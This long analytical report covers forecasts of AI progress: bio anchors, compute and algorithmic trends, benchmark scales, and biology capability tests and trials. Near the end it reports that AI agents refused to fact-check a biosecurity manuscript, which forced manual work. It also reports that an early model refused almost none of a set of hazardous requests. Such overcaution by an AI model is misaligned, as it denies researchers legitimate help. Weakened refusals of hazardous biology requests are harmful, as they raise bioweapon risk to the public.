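Cotra first asked how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative AI. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10^23. Cotra based the estimates on biology (hence "biological anchors"), for instance on the computing power of a human brain or of all animal brains over evolutionary history. They also depended on how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Cotra then combined the estimates in a weighted average.

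The other half of the model was how fast developers' resources would grow. Better algorithms count here too. If a new technique reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, it is worth as much as three times the computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers therefore multiply actual computing power by the gain in efficiency, and call the product effective computing power. If AGI needs R units of it, developers now have E, and E grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

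ln(R / E) / ln(g)

The model's median date was in the early 2050s. In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* applies the comparison to Cotra's original as well:

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest training runs | About 2.8 times (implied by the other rows) | 3.6 times |
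| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computing power | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson predicted companies' willingness to spend and the falling price of computing fairly accurately. They ignored the growing length of training runs, and this omission helps explain the gap in the first row.

The error on algorithms mattered far more. Suppose AGI needs 10^12 times the effective computing power of GPT-3. At 3.6 times a year, developers get there in about 2042. Correcting only the algorithms brings the date forward to 2033, and correcting computing power as well brings it to about 2032. (Cotra's full model is more detailed and gave a later date.)

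Cotra's main source on algorithms found that the number of operations needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, a gain of 1.3 times a year or a halving about every 32 months, partly because researchers cannot directly optimize the training of something that doesn't exist yet. But AlexNet's task was easy by then, and researchers had already found most of the possible savings, whereas many remained to be found for frontier models.

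Some techniques also produce large efficiency gains only in large training runs. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a made-up example of a design that saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Measurements on small models would miss most of that gain.

Cotra had warned that the model's treatment of algorithms had received the least work. Yet the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, blamed this on the model's use of single values rather than ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency.

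With Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was sound and that one bad input made its forecast wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much computing power AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can settle whether that estimate was wrong before AGI exists. The 2030 date changes only the growth rates and still relies on Cotra's estimate, so it is no better supported than that estimate. Not all experts reject Cotra's original date, since the LEAP panel's medians are still 2047 and 2050.

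Errors in the requirement matter less when growth is faster. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by 5.4 years at Cotra's growth rate and by 2.9 years at Epoch AI's.

### Epoch AI's inputs for 2030

*AI in 2030* projects inputs without estimating what AGI requires. Epoch AI expects the largest training run of 2030 to take about 10^29 operations, which would have kept the largest computer cluster of 2020 busy for more than 3,000 years. The hardware would cost about $200 billion, and running it would take gigawatts of power, close to the average demand of a large city. Epoch AI considered the obstacles one by one:

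| Possible obstacle | Epoch AI's answer |
|---|---|
| Money | Leading developers' revenue was tripling each year and would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Spending plans already matched the trend until 2028. |
| Data | Developers may use up public human-written text, possibly before 2027. Images, audio and video could enlarge the supply tenfold, and models can generate training data themselves. |
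| Chips | Total capacity was growing 2.3 times a year, and in theory chips can still become at least 50 times better. |
| Power | Demand from the largest training runs roughly doubles each year, but developers can spread a run over several data centres. |
| Diminishing returns | GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, the first models known to exceed GPT-4's scale, scored about as well as their computing power predicted. |

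AI models can supplement human-made training data by solving problems with checkable solutions, such as programming tasks that come with tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed only tens of millions of tokens (word fragments) of human-made data to generate trillions for training its reasoning model R1. It is less clear how well this works when answers are hard to check.

Serving customers could also leave too little computing power for training. Epoch AI replies that a company can trade one for the other. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of computing power for training and 100 for running the model. If ten times as much training lets it run the model with a tenth of the computing power, it can get the same results with 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. Companies therefore have a reason to keep increasing both.

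Chip supply leaves the least room for training runs to keep growing. The computing power used in training runs was growing four to five times a year, much faster than total chip capacity. Epoch AI notes that the largest run uses only about 2.5% of that capacity. But if both trends continue for five years, its share would reach 40% if runs grow fourfold a year, and an impossible 121% if they grow fivefold. Unless chip production speeds up, the trend in training runs can barely last until 2030 and cannot continue long after that.

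There are signs of faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch AI also reports that the chipmaker Broadcom doubled the computing power of the AI chips it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026.

### What happened by late 2026

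AI companies' revenue and spending on computing have grown faster than projected. Leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualized 8 times during 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

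On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). He added that much of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms.

Epoch AI's figure of 10^29 operations is 1,000 times the size of the largest training runs of 2025, which implies that those took about 10^26. If the trend continued, the largest runs of 2026 would take four to five times as many operations. The training runs for some record-setting Claude models were therefore at most a quarter of the expected size. If no company had exceeded 10^26 by the end of 2026, reaching 10^29 four years later would require growth of 5.6 times a year.

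But Kaplan's statement covers only most Claude models. A comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the largest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could have used more compute. Other companies may also train less efficiently than Anthropic. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes they do, although he has no access to their figures.

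A company benefits from looking efficient, but Anthropic also concluded, against its own interest, that regulators should lower the threshold for covering a developer's models from 10^26 operations to 10^25. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

Anthropic's spending is consistent with the size of its training runs if much of the money pays for experiments and for serving customers. In that case, computing power would still matter a great deal, but the size of the final training run would have become a poor measure of how much computing power a company uses.

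Epoch AI's forecasts of results have held up better than its explanation of them. It extrapolated benchmark scores using only the date and projected that SWE-bench would be solved in 2026, which it was. It gave 2030 as the outer limit for all its milestones. It explained progress as driven by computing power, with algorithms mattering mainly because they help developers use more of it. It called this a key uncertainty and said that capabilities could improve faster if computing power turned out not to be the bottleneck.

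Financing is less secure than revenue growth suggests. Epoch AI had named investor sentiment as one of the most likely causes of a slowdown. The PHLX index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported in November that the Bank of England saw growing financial risks from AI borrowing, and that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. Lower share prices could affect the clusters planned for 2029 and 2030, which companies have yet to finance, but they don't stop data centres already under construction.

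### One scale from many benchmarks

To find out how much each input contributes, researchers need a measure of capability that doesn't run out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* builds one by estimating the ability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks together, from 1,324 scores. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(C - D))),

where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its slope, which is steeper when the questions are similar in difficulty. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty.

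This works because some models have taken more than one of the tests. If one model scores 90% on an old test and 10% on a new one, the new test must be harder. The researchers can then place a later model that took only the new test on the same scale as models that took only the old one. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

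On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. A single number doesn't capture how a model's ability varies between tasks. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images.

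The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Extending this line gives about 4.4 units in October 2028. Ability on this scale also tracks METR's time horizons closely, with

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C - 4.58)

The paper converts its 2028 projection into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These are probably calendar weeks of 168 hours, because the formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, almost a working year.

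Part of the projection can already be checked. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, the line reaches 3.34 units in November 2026, which the formula converts to 38 hours. METR's latest estimates are about 40 hours, so the straight-line projection did well, although the comparison is rough.

The paper's own backtest was less favorable. A line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because reasoning models were about to appear. The researchers chose that date as a hard case. They find that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If the line from GPT-5 had continued at 0.69, it would have predicted a time horizon of 72 hours for November 2026, well above METR's estimate.

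In simulations, the scale usually detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two or three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, so a detection needs support from other evidence.

The scale's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has a similar problem with recent data. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. Epoch AI switched the index to a new statistical model between those dates, so some of the eight-point rise may come from the change of method.

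### How fast algorithms improve

With ability on one scale, the researchers could separate algorithms from computing power. They write a model's ability as

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is the number of training operations and b represents the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, because each generation used one training recipe. The average was 0.168, so doubling the computing power adds about 0.12 units.

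Among the best models, b, which reflects algorithmic progress, rose by 0.297 a year. A developer would need about six times as many operations (exp(0.297 / 0.168)) to get the same gain from computing power alone. Algorithms account for slightly more than half of the total annual gain of 0.55 units. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to computing power growing about 4.4 times a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure of four to five times.

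The estimate of six is very uncertain. The three LLaMA generations give separate estimates of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The total of 0.55 units is known much more precisely than the share due to each of the two causes, so a forecaster can extend the trend successfully without knowing those shares.

The division between computing power and algorithms matters when one of them changes. If the largest training runs stopped growing and algorithms kept adding 0.3 units a year, time horizons would double every 7.5 months instead of every four. Progress could slow further if researchers also had less computing power for experiments, which they need to find better algorithms.

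Other estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 3 in older research. These figures apply to matching a level that others have already reached, which later developers can do partly by training small models on the output of larger ones. The Rosetta Stone researchers excluded such models.

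Even the figure of 3 that reviewers used to grade Cotra may therefore be too low. Using 6 moves the arrival of AGI in the earlier worked example from 2032 to 2029.

### Missing records

All of these calculations need a capability score and an estimate of training computing power for the same model, and few models have both. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) assembled public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of training computing power. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no estimate of computing power, including all the closed systems released in 2026.

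The missing values aren't random, because companies decide what to disclose. Kaplan also said that outsiders had typically overestimated the computing power behind Claude. If analysts make this error, they credit hardware with gains that came from algorithms.

The audit also found that 73% of its quantitative results came from a single METR programme. These results share tasks and methods, so an error in the programme would affect them all. METR revised its tasks in January 2026. For seven systems measured on both versions, a doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (interval 1.02 to 1.39). Joining the two series without adjustment could make this change of scale look like faster progress.

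Costa chose the seven systems for a planned forecast, and they are not a complete list. Seven systems are too few to show whether computing power, algorithms or data caused an improvement, but a larger sample wouldn't help much if companies still withheld the figures.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI takes over part of AI research, algorithms could improve faster without larger training runs, and the better AI could then speed up research again. Projections that extend 2025 trends would miss this speedup, which is also hard to measure, as Anthropic's reports show.

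Anthropic now publishes three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The estimate that Claude leads 26% of the work comes from the first measure. That share doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the work, for the same reason that the share of code written by AI doesn't.

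Anthropic had earlier relied on a survey of its staff to judge how much its models helped them. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration well before AI could do the research alone.

METR has since attributed about 80% of Anthropic's twofold acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

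(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

To double the pace through labour alone, AI would have to multiply the researchers' work by 3.5. If the company expands its computing power at the same rate, doubling both is enough, and computing power accounts for 45% of the effect. Reducing METR's 80% by that share leaves about 44%. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had every reason to expand its computing power, since more productive researchers can make use of more experiments. In that case AI would still be an indirect cause of the whole increase, which would depend on buying more chips.

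A rival explanation doesn't involve AI systems doing AI research. The 2024 acceleration came too early for coding agents to have caused it, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing thread of short posts, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, it is a one-time gain, and forecasters shouldn't expect the pace to keep rising.

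That explanation doesn't fit newer data from OpenAI. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, considers this loss key to understanding AI progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Reasoning training comes after pretraining, so it can't have lowered this loss directly.

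A curve of loss against release date can't separate any effect of AI researchers from the effects of larger training runs or better data. The curve also covers only 13 models at one company, tested on text from that company's own code.

Even if AI is now finding better algorithms, there may not be enough computing power to use them. Techniques that pay off only at large scale bring little benefit if training runs stop growing. Davidson expects this to slow progress only slightly, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithms' efficiency every few months, at close to the scale they currently use. He asks companies to publish those measurements so that outsiders can estimate how far research can accelerate without more chips.

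## Biology question tests and the virology threshold expected after 2030

Projections based on computing power give dates for AI in general, not for particular subjects. Two forecasts about written biology tests have had very different results so far. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that AI would solve open-ended questions about laboratory protocols by 2030. In April 2026, OpenAI's models still scored below a group of scientists. Biologists and superforecasters expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test only after 2030, but it had done so by April 2025, about two months after they finished forecasting.

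### Questions about failed experiments

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can work out why an experiment went wrong. The research organization FutureHouse wrote the multiple-choice questions by adding a serious error to a common published protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) for each one. Each question describes the laboratory result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require a short written answer. This version is harder and more realistic, because a scientist whose experiment has failed doesn't get a list of possible causes to choose from.

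Epoch AI based its forecast on the open-ended version because models had recently solved some of the first multiple-choice tests on protocols and scientific literature. It fitted an S-curve, as it had for SWE-bench Verified, and concluded that models were on course to solve open-ended biology question tests by 2030, "albeit with large uncertainty".

The curve was based on little data. OpenAI adapted the open-ended questions itself, which limits how many models have scores, and Epoch AI's method keeps only the scores that set a record. The test also has only 108 questions, so a model that scores about 50% could plausibly score nine percentage points higher or lower on another 108 of the same kind.

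OpenAI gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, and their consensus score was 54%. GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, reportedly scored 43.8%, or about 11 fewer correct answers. In April, all the models in OpenAI's comparison, including the new GPT-5.5, were still below 54%. Newer models may have passed that level since, but the best score would have to rise much further before the test could be considered solved.

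Progress on SWE-bench Verified gives a rough idea of how long that might take. For the ProtocolQA score to rise from 43.8% to 95%, its logit has to rise by 3.19. On SWE-bench Verified, the logit rose by either 1.24 or 0.51 during 2025, depending on whether o3 counts towards the starting score. ProtocolQA would reach 95% in September 2028 at the faster pace and in May 2032 at the slower one. Epoch AI's forecast of 2030 falls between these dates, so it is still plausible, but progress on biology questions may not match progress on software repairs.

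The test's ceiling may also be below 100%. Experienced scientists agree with the answer key only 54% of the time, so either the questions are very hard or some of the expected answers are too narrow. If a quarter of the questions had faulty answer keys, the highest legitimate score would be 75%, and a model at 43.8% would already be past the midpoint of its S-curve.

Even a perfect score on biology question tests would reflect only part of a biologist's work. Epoch AI expects AI to help with reading the literature, debugging experiments and analysing results by 2030, but it expects laboratory experiments to remain essential. It found no benchmark that fully covers answering an open research question, from proposing a hypothesis to choosing the experiments.

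### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test also covers laboratory problems, but AI has outperformed experts on it since 2025. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to reduce catastrophic biological risks, wrote the multiple-choice questions, some of which include images. Specialists typically score about 22%. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took the test, even on questions from their own areas of expertise.

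SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's newest flagship model a score of about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. The model scored about the same on a revised version of the test that is harder to answer through shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its lead over people.

It seems odd that AI should be far above experts on one troubleshooting test and below them on another. One reason is that the human scores measure different things, as OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 show:

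| Test | Type of answer | Human score | Models in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 22.1% (median specialist) | All above |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Short written answer | 54% (consensus of experts) | All below |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Multiple choice | 80% (consensus of experts) | GPT-5.5 below, GPT-5.5 Pro just above |

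A group can score much higher than its members. Suppose three virologists each know the answers to 22% of the questions, and what each one knows is independent of what the others know. If the group is right whenever at least one member is, it scores

1 - 0.78³ = 53%.

Real groups gain less, because their members know many of the same things and sometimes talk each other out of a right answer. But comparing AI with a median specialist instead of a group can still change whether it appears to be ahead. On a fourth test, built from procedures that aren't available online, OpenAI compares models with the 80th percentile score among 12 experts, which was 36.4%.

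### The forecast that AI would need until after 2030

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would reach certain capabilities and how much each capability would increase the risk of an epidemic. One capability was outperforming the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

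In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The institute invited the generalists because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting contests.

Respondents first estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some capability. The experts' median estimate was initially 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team in early 2026. Over ten years, an annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, and one of 1.5% to about 14%.

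The median respondent didn't expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. Because the experts thought this capability would raise the risk so much, the researchers worked with SecureBio to check whether AI already had it, and found that o3 matched the top team. AI probably also had a second capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

The respondents therefore expected the virology threshold to be at least five years away, but a model reached it within months, possibly before they answered. TIME reports that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. OpenAI announced o3 that December, although the model it released in April may have differed from the announced version.

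### Why the forecast was so late

Respondents probably didn't know how well current models did on the test. According to TIME, they were unaware that SecureBio was already testing AI systems on it, and SecureBio published its results only in April 2025. AI Digest's respondents, who answered that same winter, saw the best scores so far, and most of their benchmark forecasts were fairly close. The virologists' question would have been much easier if respondents had seen a current score, because they could have seen how small the remaining gap was.

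Missing scores can't fully explain the underestimate, since a forecaster who doesn't know the starting point should allow for the possibility that AI is already close to the threshold. The researchers had also recruited people for their knowledge of biology or their record in geopolitics, not for their knowledge of AI, so those recruits may not have known that reasoning models were just then raising scores on many tests. But AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely, and they too underestimated how much it could help people with biological threats.

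The description of the milestone may also have misled people. The median specialist gets fewer than a quarter of the questions right, but "a top team of virologists" suggests near-perfect answers. Anyone who imagined a team scoring 90% would have chosen a later date.

Respondents may also have thought of the test as a measure of practical skill. The list of capabilities included both test scores and effects on what people could do in a laboratory, and most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. If they treated all of these as signs of the same broad advance, they would have given late dates to the written tests too. Answering written questions turned out to be easier for AI than helping people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, in a later trial with novices,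 AI helped much less in the laboratory than forecasters expected.

### Did the risk rise to 1.5%?

TIME's headline was that current AI could make pandemics five times more likely. That claim follows from the survey only if respondents would still have answered 1.5% after learning that AI had already passed the test. Someone who expects a milestone after 2030, but has to imagine it in early 2026, may picture AI having advanced unusually fast in every way, and their estimate would then include the danger from those other advances.

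Another pair of answers suggests that the experts took a high score on a written virology test as a sign of much wider abilities. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched virologists on the test, and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Enabling that many people to make the virus should be much more dangerous than answering questions about it. The difference may be chance, but the experts clearly didn't think the practical ability was far more dangerous.

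*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk by combining historical cases with expert judgement. It assumes that AI increases the share of science graduates who could make a virus like influenza by ten percentage points and helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year and implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the estimate gave forecasts with similar medians but high uncertainty. The increase is comparable to the one in the survey, but it depends on what people can do with AI, which a question test doesn't measure.

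Events are unlikely to show soon which estimate of the annual risk is right. The chance of 20 years without such an epidemic is 74% if the risk is 1.5% and 94% if it is 0.3%, so even two decades without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

The survey is more useful for comparing safeguards. In the scenario in which AI helps half of non-experts, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' refusals and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The respondents' poor record of predicting AI progress casts less doubt on this result, because it depends mostly on how well such controls work, and many respondents worked on biosecurity.

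### How companies judge biological risk

While models scored below experts, a company could cite question tests as evidence that its model was not very dangerous. That argument no longer works for virology, because AI outscored the virologists in 2025. A score of 61% still leaves plenty of room for improvement on the test, but nobody knows which higher score would mean a serious increase in risk.

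OpenAI has two thresholds for biology, High and Critical, and adds safeguards when it treats a model as High. It gives this rating even to models that don't specialize in biology. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) applies it to a coding model, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies it to all three versions of GPT-5.6, including the cheapest.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High despite mixed test results. The model did better than specialists on virology questions but worse than the consensus of experts on ProtocolQA. On a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, it scored 0.4%, below the 50% that OpenAI had set as the level of concern. The US government's AI testing centre found no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI regards its test results as a lower limit on what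 a model can do, because better prompts or further training might bring out more.

OpenAI also looks for sudden jumps. If a new model scores 30 points higher than its predecessor on a set of biochemistry questions, OpenAI investigates further. GPT-5.5 gained 1.35 points. Companies now release models every few months, so comparing each model only with the last one can miss a large cumulative change. Ten releases that each gained three points would add up to 30 without triggering an investigation.

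Anthropic has a lower threshold for AI that could help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for novel kinds. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold.

Companies also test how much AI helps people with written work. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave 33 biologists with PhD-level training a planning exercise. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although even the best plans would not have fully worked. Across eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but less accurate than the AI alone. These tests are closer to what the thresholds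 describe than a model's own score is, but they still show only what people can do on paper.

The higher threshold is harder to test because a question about a truly new threat has no answer key. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) collects other methods that OpenAI has started to try. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, it runs several weeks of harmless laboratory work in a simulation, though OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. Two leading experts in pandemic science also questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and found it weak at thinking of new threats. Their finding supports the view that leading models are still below the higher threshold, but it is the judgement of two people about one model.

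In his November 2026 post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's judgement but doubts that such tests would reveal a step change in advance. The virology test is a good reason to take this doubt seriously, because AI surpassed the top team while most experts still thought it was far from doing so, and people outside SecureBio learned of it only when the results came out.

Testing before release can still catch a change that has already happened. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before its release, and found no distinct step change in its biological capabilities. The model did slightly better than earlier models on two tests and worse on two others. SecureBio's most important finding was that, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of a set of hazardous requests, whereas earlier models had refused all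 of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. A test of knowledge alone would have missed the drop in refusals, because SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its knowledge scores.

Stronger safeguards also hinder legitimate research. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes asking AI agents to check the facts in a manuscript reviewing biosecurity tests. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner finished the checking by hand.

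## The wet-lab trial and what forecasters expected of it

Forecasters expected AI to take much longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. But a similar group overestimated how much AI would help novices with practical laboratory work. They expected AI to more than double the share of novices who completed three demanding tasks, but the novices with AI did no better than those without it.

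### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The forecasts concerned a randomized controlled trial run from June to August 2025 by Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI's abilities in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, though half came from biological sciences.

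Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3. The models ran without the filters that normally block hazardous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. Participants then had up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, where staff gave them goals but no instructions.

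The five tasks represent skills that a person would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. The scientists who checked the results didn't know who had used AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

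| Task | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), but passed it when the researchers counted only the 128 people who had attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). With five tasks and two ways of counting participants, one such result could easily be luck.

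### What a trial of this size could detect

The main comparison depends on only nine people who completed the core tasks, five without AI and four with it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

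Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Groups of 75 would have been large enough at those rates but were too small at the actual ones. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the true completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a significant difference. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit, but little evidence for or against a modest one.

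After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

For the three core tasks together, the same model estimates a factor of 1.32, although the AI group completed them slightly less often. The estimate can exceed 1 because the model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so better results on the other tasks raise it. The assumption is reasonable, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

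Participants with AI also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. They had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, all except the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a lead at the start carries through to later steps.

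### The forecasts beforehand

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks. The table gives their median forecasts, and the last column shows the forecast with AI divided by the forecast without it.

| | Internet alone | Internet and AI | Ratio |
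|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' medians came closest to the actual completion rates, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists', even though the virologists knew the most about the work. Perhaps people who routinely do such work forget how hard it is for a beginner. The researchers' plans, which drew on expert advice and a pilot, were also too optimistic.

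The trial is much stronger evidence about how many novices succeed than about how much AI changes that number. All three groups of forecasters clearly overestimated how well novices with AI would do. If the true completion rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes in a group of 77 would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would have been about one in 280.

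It is less clear that the forecasters overestimated the ratio. Even if AI had doubled the rate from 8% to 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than half the time. The virologists' forecasts were the closest by ratio. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the rate by 1.33, and the statistical model later estimated 1.32. The match is partly luck, because the interval around that estimate runs from 0.69 to 2.35, but it is a reason not to conclude that superforecasters understood AI's effect better than virologists did. The differences between the groups could also be due to chance, since there were only 17 virologists.

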